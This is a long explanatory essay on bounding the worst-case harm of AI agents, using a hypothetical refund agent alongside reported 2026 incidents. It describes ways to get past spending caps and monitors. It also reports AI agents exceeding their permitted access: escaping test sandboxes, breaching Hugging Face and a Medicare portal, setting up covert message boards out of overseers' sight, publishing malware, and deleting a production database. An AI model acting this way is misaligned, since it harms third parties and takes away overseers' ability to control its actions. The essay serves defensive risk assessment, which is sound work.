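Splitting a large payment into smaller ones defeats a cap on single transactions. With only the $500 cap, the agent could pay out $9 million in 18,000 separate refunds. A cap on the total prevents this if it covers everything the agent does. In one of Muruaga's tests, a budget of two transfers blocked the third. In another, an agent read data in one session and sent it out in the next, and the system allowed it because its record of earlier actions resets each session. Muruaga's budgets are also set per session, so if each of the retailer's customer conversations were a new session, the agent could get hundreds of new budgets a day.

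Splitting across time works in much the same way. If the retailer's $20,000 cap resets at midnight, the agent can pay out $40,000 in 40 minutes, half in the last 20 minutes of one day and half in the first 20 minutes of the next. The retailer can avoid this by applying the cap to any 24-hour period.

Copies of the agent can also overshoot a shared cap by acting at the same time. Suppose the copies have already paid out $19,500, and two of them each check whether another $500 would fit. Both checks pass, so both copies pay and the total reaches $20,500. Muruaga's system avoids this by deducting from the budget before each action runs. Muruaga's proof about prohibited combinations also assumes that the system checks actions one at a time.

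Some limits measure the wrong thing. Muruaga's system checks the type of action an agent is taking and the resource it acts on, but not details such as the amount of a payment. A $5 refund and a $500 refund would use up the same amount of the budget. InjecAgent also includes 510 attacks that do direct harm rather than steal data, and 60.4% of them still succeeded with the full list of prohibited combinations in place, because each needed only one permitted action. Muruaga leaves checks on details to other software, so the retailer would need its $500 cap as well. Muruaga's limit on emails is similarly weak because it counts bytes rather than customers. If the agent could compress each record from 100 bytes to 25, one email would disclose 80 records instead of 20. Likewise, a thief who could compress a terabyte of weights to a quarter of its size would need 2.9 days to steal it instead of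 11.6.

The hardest failure to rule out is a **second channel**, a route to the same harm that the limit doesn't cover. The $20,000 cap worked as intended, but the email tool could still give away $9 million in vouchers because vouchers didn't pass through the payment software. The new email limits don't cover the short reference line that appears on a customer's card statement with each refund, which could also carry someone else's details out of the company. Large developers have this difficulty too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* lists reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls among the work the company still had to do.

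If the same kind of harm can occur through several channels, each with its own cap, the retailer has to add the caps. The sum leaves out any channel missing from the inventory, however much harm that channel could do.

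## Permission scopes as evidence

A channel missing from the inventory matters only if the agent can use it. The retailer can list the resources and operations it formally grants the agent and have software refuse everything else, rather than try to think of every way the agent could do harm. This list is the agent's permission scope.

Suppose the refund agent's scope covers customer records, refunds of up to $500 and email to the customer whose case is open, but not payroll. If software outside the model checks every action against that scope, and no other route leads to payroll, the agent can't directly change anyone's salary, even if someone hijacks it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software log in. An agent can't misuse a credential that nobody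 issued, however it reasons, so this protection should hold as agents become more capable.

Predicting the agent's behavior can't give the same assurance. Shi and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. They imagine an agent told to simulate a program and delete the system's files only if that program stops. A perfect safety checker for such agents could also tell whether any program ever stops, which is impossible (the halting problem). The proof concerns what an agent will attempt, though Shi and colleagues conclude that fixed permissions cannot govern agents. If the computer refuses the deletion, there is no need to predict whether the agent will attempt it.

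A permission scope is not evidence that actions within its limits are harmless. The refund agent, for example, can still pay $500 refunds to the wrong people until it reaches its daily cap.

### Granted and effective permissions

The retailer wrote its list from what it meant to grant, and the agent may be able to do more. *CreepScope* (2026) separates the permissions that an agent has formally received, those it can reach through its active credentials, those it uses and those its task requires. Suppose the refund agent logs in to the payment software with an old finance department account, which can also pay suppliers up to $250,000 at a time:

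| Operation | Granted | Reachable | Used | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the record of a customer with no open case | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay a supplier | No | Yes | No | No |

The last row raises ρ for money from $500 to $250,000, and the $20,000 cap doesn't limit this increase because it applies only to refunds. A ceiling on harm has to account for everything the agent can reach. The simulator in *CreepScope* contains no hidden routes, so its granted and reachable permissions are identical, but nobody can assume the same of a real deployment.

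Effective permissions also include whatever the agent can reach without a valid credential of its own. They differ from granted permissions for several common reasons.

Credentials often grant too much access or stay valid too long. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to agents' tools, explains that permissions accumulate because developers request more access when they add a feature to a tool but don't give it up when they retire the feature. An agent with several tools has the combined access of all of them, and so does anyone who hijacks it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) adds that coding agents can often read credentials that are broader or longer-lived than their task requires.

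A wrong setting can connect systems that people believe are separate, such as a developer's test environment and the company's live database. A software flaw can do the same even when every setting is right. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review of the settings could not have ruled this out.

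Other programs may also act for the agent with permissions of their own. Many agents reach outside services through connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that these connectors often store a user's authorization and reuse it for later requests without distinguishing between callers. Any agent that can contact such a connector may be able to act with that user's authority. People can also extend what an agent can do. If the refund agent leaves a note asking a clerk to send a customer $3,000 by bank transfer, and the clerk does so, the agent has caused a payment six times its limit.

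### Delegation

An agent that hands work to another agent raises a similar problem, and Muruaga proves that under certain conditions this cannot widen the blast radius. Let p₀ be the person who starts a task, p₁ the agent that person instructs, p₂ an agent that p₁ instructs, and so on. The theorem states that for every i ≥ 1:

BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)

BR_max is again the set of resources that an agent has permission to use and enough budget left to use. A sub-agent therefore can't reach any resource that the agent instructing it couldn't reach.

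At each handover, software outside the model sets the sub-agent's scope to the overlap between its parent's scope and the permissions for the sub-agent's role, so it can't include anything outside the parent's scope. The sub-agent also can't have more budget left than its parent, because it inherits what its parent has used and can't receive a higher maximum. The set therefore can't grow at any handover.

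Suppose the refund agent has a budget of 1.6 and has used 0.6. It has 1.0 left, which is enough to use a production database with a score of 0.88. If it starts a sub-agent with a maximum of 1.4, the 0.6 already used still counts, so the sub-agent has 0.8 left and can't use the database. The theorem doesn't require this reduction, so a retailer could give every sub-agent its parent's full scope and budget and still satisfy it.

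The theorem assumes that scopes only narrow, that used budget carries over, and that each resource has the same score throughout the chain. Muruaga also assumes that attackers can't compromise the login system, the software that checks permissions or the audit records, and can't forge digital signatures. Muruaga tested the system on 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight handovers, and all produced the expected result.

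These assumptions cover only permissions that the checking software controls. If a sub-agent finds the old finance login, or uses a connector that has stored someone else's authorization, it may have access that its parent didn't.

The theorem also compares each agent only with the one above it. Suppose the refund agent has 1.0 of its budget left and starts five sub-agents, each of which keeps its own count. Each can spend up to 1.0, so the theorem still holds for each one, but together they can spend 5.0. To prevent this, all five have to draw on one shared budget. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists reliably enforcing shared limits as a remaining gap for this approach.

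### How much access goes unused

Several studies have compared the access that people and programs hold with the access they use or need. The largest gaps are in ordinary computing. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 cloud applications and used a program to infer the permissions each one needed. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions, of which the applications needed 1,896. A few very broad grants account for much of that difference, since the median application held nine permissions and needed one. Most applications applied one set of permissions to all their functions. The excess was considerably smaller in the 52 that set permissions separately for each function.

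Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) and Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) present a joint study of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions and opened 9% of the sensitive data they could access. 31% of the workers could change or delete sensitive data. Both companies sell security products, and a permission used once a year for the annual accounts would count as unused. The figures still matter for AI because a company that lets an agent log in as an employee gives it all of that employee's access.

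There is less evidence about agents themselves. People extend agents with skills, which are packages of instructions and code. *SkillScope* (2026) found about 6,600 skills that collected more information or performed more operations than their tasks required. The instructions caused more of this excess than the code did. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios where a tool with less access would have been enough. Six models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

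These studies measure how much people could remove from a scope, but they don't show whether the scope is complete, because the count omits permissions nobody knows about. Removing 96% of an agent's permissions also doesn't lower the ceiling by 96%. If the refund agent loses access to a thousand harmless reports but keeps the finance login, ρ is still $250,000.

Weighting permissions by harm only partly solves this. *Ajar* (2026) gives an unnecessary action a weight from 1, for reading something or writing a draft, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. It calculates the weighted share of unnecessary actions that a defense allows. Suppose an agent could make 27 unnecessary reads and one unnecessary payment. A defense that blocks only the payment and one that blocks only the reads would both score 50%, although the retailer would much prefer the first.

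### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that a configuration error had given some Claude models access to the open internet during tests of how well they could break into computer systems. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organization's network, in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular. Staff at both companies believed the models had no internet access, and the models were told so in their prompts.

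OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By July 24, it had found three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything.

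In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that in one run the model had also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for less than an hour before PyPI removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its company's credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

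In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a second configuration error prevented it from stopping. Anthropic's first review missed this run because it overlooked a group of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

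Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. This conclusion matters for estimating how likely such attacks are. Under either explanation, an estimate of the maximum harm based on the intended scope would have been too low, because it would have counted only fictional systems.

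The staff's confidence added little to the evidence, because nobody had tested the connection. A history without known incidents wouldn't have added much either, because before July Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. With six runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have missed all six about 96% of the time. Trying once to open an outside website from an affected machine would have shown that it was online.

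The fault was also easy to repair. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had fixed the problem the same day. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

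The statement "You have no internet access" was false, and it may have made real systems look like part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write instructions such as "You should not access the internet." The new wording is clearer, but it doesn't block access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the same point about an incident in which a warning in the prompt left an agent able to reach both a database and the data needed to restore it.

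Anthropic measured how well an instruction works by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with and without a message telling the model to use only the systems named in its task. When the message was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the model had taken three more turns since the message, it stopped in only 40%. Without the message, it never stopped. An instruction can therefore greatly reduce expected harm, but it can't lower the maximum, because the model could still continue.

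Many commercial products rely on a second AI system to check the agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer such guardrails as the only alternative to constantly asking the user for permission. Anthropic tested one of its own guardrails, which judges each action before it runs, on three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the research model. Such a guardrail operates outside the agent's model and can prevent a lot of harm, but it depends on another model's judgment, so the retailer can't treat it as a fixed limit.

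### Checking a scope

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of checks, several of which would also work for the retailer.

The retailer should find each login and key that the agent can use or read, then look up everything it allows in the system that accepts it. This would show that the finance login can pay suppliers, whereas the agent's own settings show only that it can connect to the payment software. The retailer should then replace the login with one that can only pay refunds. As *The Vulnerability With No CVE* argues, the best remedy for excess access is usually to change what the agent can do, and a software update alone is rarely enough.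 Anthropic tells evaluators to keep the keys to its models outside the test environment. The retailer could similarly keep the payment key in the gateway that checks the agent's actions, where the agent can't read it.

The retailer's staff should test the agent's permission limits by using its computer and credentials to attempt a $501 refund, a small supplier payment and an email to a customer with no open case. They should send these requests directly to the tools. If they asked the agent to send them and it refused, they would not learn whether the tools would have blocked them.

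Muruaga tested permission checks separately from the model's good behavior by inserting a harmful action right after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of a normal task and an attack. The checks blocked every attempt to steal data. The attack success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate things such as calendar entries and scheduled payments. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a type of action that the legitimate task also required.

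Fixed tests can find only the escape routes that somebody thought of. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. An escape shows that the scope was wrong, but a failed attempt shows only that this model didn't get out in the time allowed, and newer models are better at breaching boundaries.

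Someone who didn't build the environment should test its network access by trying to connect from inside it to an address that ought to be unreachable, and should check the network's own records for connections that got through. Anthropic's default for cybersecurity tests is to allow only the connection to the model. The refund agent also needs the payment, email and customer record systems, so the retailer should allow those too and block everything else.

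**The checks need repeating after each change.** An update can open a route that was closed the day before, and a new model may find one that its predecessor missed. Anthropic requires evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. When it examined its recent internal evaluations, it found no cases in which a model had broken out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. The easiest approach for the retailer is to run its forbidden requests automatically after every change and suspend the agent's access if any succeeds.

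## Measuring time to detection

If an agent finds a route that the permission checks missed, the harm depends on how long it can use that route before someone notices. The retailer has assumed that its finance staff would notice a problem within six hours, but it has never measured this.

### Where the clock starts and stops

"Time to detection" can refer to several different periods. Suppose the refund agent emails other customers' details to someone with an open case:

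| Moment | Example | Time since the first harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | The email goes out at 2 a.m. on Monday | None |
| First recorded trace | The mail log records it | 1 second |
| First alert | Software flags it at 5 a.m. | 3 hours |
| Recognition by someone able to act | A manager who can have the agent's access revoked reads the email at 8 a.m. and sees that it is a leak | 6 hours |
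| Notice to those harmed | The retailer tells the affected customers at 2 p.m. on Thursday | 3.5 days |

The time to detection is six hours, because that is how long it took for someone who could respond to recognize the harm. To look good, a retailer could truthfully say that its systems detected the leak in three hours, or even in one second, but the agent can keep sending emails while an alert is unread.

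The log is still needed to work out later when the leak began. Notifying customers matters because they can't watch for fraud until they know about the leak, so the harm to them may keep growing after the agent has stopped.

### OpenAI's Hugging Face timeline

Published figures for OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 differ because they measure different periods. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reported roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation of its role to Hugging Face. The delay was almost ten weeks if measured from the agents' first unauthorized message.

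The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal file server, asking other agents for a missing file. The server gradually became an unauthorized message board. On May 26, agents used it to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the significance was not apparent to the leaders who later handled the incident.

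A security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had taken over the server with administrator access. They rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, and the tests resumed on July 7.

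The agents were back on the internet on July 8. On July 10 they obtained working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and over the next three days they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The decisive alert at OpenAI came on July 19, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.

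| Starting point | Date | Days until the decisive alert (July 19) | Days until OpenAI made the link (July 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First file that agents are known to have written to the server | April 20 | 90 | 91 |
| First unauthorized message | May 12 | 68 | 69 |
| Unintended internet access | May 26 | 54 | 55 |
| First alert | June 27 | 22 | 23 |
| Outage | July 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Hugging Face credentials obtained | July 10 | 9 | 10 |
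| Code run on Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | 8 | 9 |

An estimate that covers only the damage to Hugging Face might start from July 11. If it counts any unauthorized use of someone else's account, it would have to start from May 13, 67 days before the decisive alert, when agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials belonging to other people. Agents also wrote files to the site on May 26, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting that activity to the July breach.

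To estimate maximum harm, it is safest to start measuring from the first action outside the agents' permitted boundaries, even if it harms nobody. The note of May 12 did no damage by itself, but the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the original was in use. Starting early lengthens the measured delay and may count many harmless actions, but it is less likely to leave out the preparation for a serious one.

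When the delay ends is also debatable. On June 27, people who could have stopped the test knew about the message board but did not recognize it as dangerous, so they had not yet detected the harm. They recognized a security breach on July 5. A company that ended its measurement on that date would report a delay of 54 days from the first message, although its agents regained internet access three days later. Recognition should count as detection only if the responders understand enough to stop the right thing.

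Large amounts of data can make detection harder. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes an account in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

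The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If the company had measured its delay only up to the alert, it would have left out this damage.

An AI can also take many actions in a few days. The Record reported that Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 attack events. Each event may not correspond to exactly one action, but k was probably in the thousands even if we count only the breach itself.

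### Notice in the Medicare case

Another OpenAI agent had been researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on June 19. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

After a review of billions of past runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, at least 29 days after documenting the breach. Faster monitoring would not have shortened that second delay.

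The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, 88 days after the breach. Until then, someone else could have found and used the same weakness. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The known consequences were limited. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor" because the agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. Marles also said that the system had not been compromised in any way. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, which said that the model had run instructions on the server and created a small test file there.

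For some incidents, outsiders can't calculate the delay. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. The traces were public, and the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, but OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the activity. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The EU requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Such deadlines can speed up reporting, but only once the developer has found the incident.

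### What random review can catch

A cheap way to look for harm is to have staff review a random sample of the agent's actions. If they review a fraction f, each harmful action has a probability of 1 − f of escaping. If the agent takes m harmful actions and the reviewers select each action independently, the probability that all of them escape is:

(1 − f)^m

When reviewers sample 1% of actions, they miss a single harmful action 99% of the time. The agent has to take 299 harmful actions before the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

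The retailer can work out the same chance for the number of harmful actions that would reach each of its thresholds:

| Harmful actions | What they could do | Chance that all escape 1% review | Chance that all escape 10% review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay out $500 | 99% | 90% |
| 20 emails | Mislead 20 customers | 82% | 12% |
| 50 emails | Disclose 1,000 records | 61% | 0.5% |
| 100 refunds | Pay out $50,000 | 37% | 0.003% |

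At 1% review, the agent would probably reach either email threshold before a reviewer saw anything wrong. The retailer would have to review about 14% of the agent's emails to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 misleading ones. It would also have to review them quickly, since staff who read a sample on Friday can't stop an email sent on Monday.

The formula assumes that reviewers always recognize harm when they see it. If they recognize it with probability d, each harmful action goes undetected with probability 1 − fd. If reviewers recognize only half the harmful actions they see, it takes 598 harmful actions, instead of 299, to reach the same 95% chance of detection. For the $3 overpayments that staff mark as correct, d is zero, so reviewing more actions will not detect them.

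Random review is much better at finding widespread misbehavior than at finding the first instance of it. According to Forlini, investigators identified 1,200 agents that had used OpenAI's message board. If staff had read a random 1% of the agents' transcripts, they would have had about a one in 170,000 chance of missing all 1,200, but a 99% chance of missing the agent that left the first note on May 12.

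Software can check every action, which raises f to 100%, but the result then depends entirely on d. Someone has to measure how often the software misses real harm and how long a person takes to respond when the software catches it.

### Planted tests

The most direct way to measure time to detection is to plant a test event. The retailer's staff could use the agent's credentials to send a suspicious refund to an account the retailer controls, without warning the finance team. They would record how long it takes someone who can revoke the agent's access to recognize the problem. They should run such tests at random times, including nights and holidays, and test each kind of harm separately, because a misleading email may take much longer to notice than a missing $500.

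OpenAI is adding tripwires, traps designed to reveal an intruder, and programs that regularly test whether its controls work. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Both periods start only after detection, so neither target limits the time from the first harmful action to its detection.

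OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but the company had improved its monitoring for this kind of behavior during the investigation. Planted tests of a kind the monitoring's designers hadn't seen would be more convincing. In a related check, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the results of a monitor for cheating with examples that people had identified by hand. It treated the amount of cheating detected as a lower bound because the monitor could still miss some.

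The sampling formula also applies to planted tests, so a few of them can't rule out occasional slow detection. Suppose staff recognize all 20 planted events within six hours. Even if 14% of such events took longer, there would be about a 5% chance of that result. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% take longer, the retailer would need 299 successful tests in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to events like the ones it planted.

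Like the permission checks, these tests need repeating whenever the retailer changes the model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report for AISI, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Why the average is the wrong figure

Suppose staff recognize 19 of the 20 planted events in two hours each. The last one begins at 10 p.m. on the Friday before a public holiday, and nobody reads the alert until 8 a.m. on Tuesday, 82 hours later. The mean detection time is six hours, the figure the retailer has been using.

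A real fault that began on that Friday could do far more damage than an estimate based on the mean would show. The agent can pay out $20,000 in any 24-hour period, so in 82 hours it could reach the cap four times and pay out $80,000, which exceeds the retailer's $50,000 limit. The retailer should therefore use the slowest case to calculate the ceiling, and report how many tests it ran. The mean is more useful for estimating expected harm.

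The slowest case in 20 tests isn't a maximum, because the next one could be slower. The retailer could cap one part of the delay by having software suspend the agent if nobody answers an alert within an hour. OpenAI is working on something similar for its tests. An automatic suspension would have stopped the retailer's agent on Friday night, but it wouldn't limit harm that never triggers an alert.

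### Incidents that nobody has found

Retrospective review can find some of the harm that staff missed at the time. The retailer would search its old records with better software, then trace each problem back to its earliest sign. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way, and it is also how Anthropic discovered in August a break-in from January. The starting date can keep moving back as investigators look further. For example, OpenAI describes its April 20 file only as the earliest *confirmed* one of 2026.

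Comparing two independent ways of finding harm gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the retailer's software finds 40 bad refunds, its staff find 20, and 15 appear on both lists. The software found three-quarters of the refunds that staff found. If it also found three-quarters of all bad refunds, there were about 53 in total. The two lists contain 45 different refunds, so about eight are still missing.

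This estimate is too low if the same refunds are hard for both staff and software to spot. AI News reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had flagged every interaction that employees independently reported, as well as others. The fish method would estimate that the monitoring had missed nothing, even though it may have missed behavior that employees also find hard to recognize.

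Known incidents also understate the typical delay because slow discoveries take time to enter the data. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate for a year, and staff find half of them after seven days and the other half after 300 days. At the end of the year, staff will know about nearly all of the quick ones but only the slow ones that began in the first 65 days. The average delay among known incidents will be 52 days. The true average is 153.5 days, and even that assumes staff eventually find every incident.

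METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, no agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent that hid its actions this way would be much less likely to appear in the collection.

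The retailer should therefore measure detection time separately for each kind of harm and include planted events that no one has noticed yet. If an event has gone unnoticed for 30 days, the retailer should record its delay as "more than 30 days", because leaving it out would make detection look faster than it is.

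## Measuring time to remediation and finding what cannot be undone

Suppose the account that the refund agent uses to mark orders as refunded can also delete the retailer's order database. At 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, the agent deletes it. Staff recognize the problem at 2:20, and the cleanup begins:

| Stage | Finished when | Time since detection |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | It starts no new actions | 10 minutes |
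| Revoke its access | None of its logins or keys works | 2 hours |
| Restore the data | The shop can take orders again | 7 hours |
| Repair effects on others | Every customer with a missing order has the goods or a refund | 9 days |
| Change the model | A corrected version passes its tests and replaces the old one | 6 weeks |

The time to containment is two hours, because a sub-agent or a thief could use the agent's keys until then. The time to remediation is nine days. The stages overlap, so the retailer shouldn't add their durations together. It should finish revoking access before it restores the data, because otherwise the agent could delete the restored database too.

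Stopping an agent is usually much faster than retraining it because nobody has to know why it went wrong. To retrain it, developers have to find the cause, collect examples, then train and test a new version, and months may pass between versions. Revoking access can also be slow when there are many accounts. Rob Elsey, an executive at the British retailer Co-op, told the UK Parliament that during an ordinary cyberattack on the company, staff saw the malicious behavior within minutes but then spent 12 to 24 hours locking accounts and restricting access.

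Harm can keep growing after the agent has stopped. If the retailer loses $1,500 an hour while it can't take orders, the outage costs $11,000, of which only $750 comes before the agent stops at 2:30. The damage per action therefore depends partly on how fast the retailer can recover:

loss from a deletion = hourly loss × (time to detection + time to restore) + value of data that nobody can restore

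### Timed restoration drills

Many companies have a written recovery target that they have never tested. If the retailer relied on an untested target of four hours, it would estimate the cost of the outage at $6,500 instead of $11,000. Jarmak's approach is to state what a test is supposed to show, then cause faults on purpose and measure the recovery.

The retailer could run an unannounced drill in which staff treat the order database as lost and rebuild it on a separate machine, using only the backups. The clock starts when the person on duty is told of the loss and stops when someone has placed and refunded a test order. The test order is needed because the shop's software may not work with the restored data, even after a "restore complete" message. Some drills should take place at night or while the usual administrator is away. As with detection, the ceiling should use the slowest result.

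A successful drill can still be misleading. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure may rely on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the means of recovery. If the agent can read the password for the backups, it can delete them along with the database. Staff should therefore run the drill without any login or machine that the agent can reach.

They should also measure how much data is missing. If the last backup ran at 3 a.m., the restored database is 11 hours out of date. Staff can find this gap by looking up the newest order in the restored copy, then count the missing orders by comparing the copy with the payment company's list. With nightly backups the gap can reach 24 hours, and each backup that fails unnoticed adds another 24.

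The backup also has to predate the harm. Suppose the agent spends ten days entering wrong addresses before anyone notices. If the retailer keeps backups for only seven days, every one of them contains errors. The retailer needs to keep backups for longer than it could take to detect an error.

Restoring an old copy can cause new losses. Between 3 a.m. and 2 p.m. the agent paid about 220 refunds averaging $30, and the restored database has no record of them. If the agent restarts, it could pay the same $6,600 again. The same can happen on a smaller scale if someone stops the agent after a refund goes out but before the order record shows it. Jarmak's remedy is to give each payment an identifier before sending it, so the payment software can recognize a repeat and return the earlier result. A drill should test this by stopping the agent partway through a payment.

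### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the loss of PocketOS's live database to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for a key that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the production database with a single request, which according to Crane took nine seconds.

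Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts describe a key with far more access than its job required. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that the key could also delete databases. Crane also says Railway's keys couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disagrees in part, because Railway already offered keys limited to a single project or environment. This key covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

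A key limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. A project key for managing the live site's domains might still have permitted it, because Abdelwahab describes limits on where such a key works but not on which operations it allows.

At first, the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deleted its backups, so Crane believed the volume's backups were gone. On Saturday, as rental customers arrived to collect their cars, Crane helped the rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were still being charged even though the restored database had no account for them. Crane expected fixing this to take weeks.

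Railway then recovered the missing data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's April 27 announcement and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also says the customer has "all their data" back. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

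Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had waited without learning whether Railway could recover the data. The recovery itself took two to three days. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so detection was not the problem. A faster shutdown would not have saved the database either, because a single action did the harm.

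If PocketOS had estimated its maximum loss the day before, it should have counted three months of data. Railway had other copies, but PocketOS hadn't tested recovering from them and didn't know how long that would take. The later recovery reduced the actual loss, but the estimate would still have been correct.

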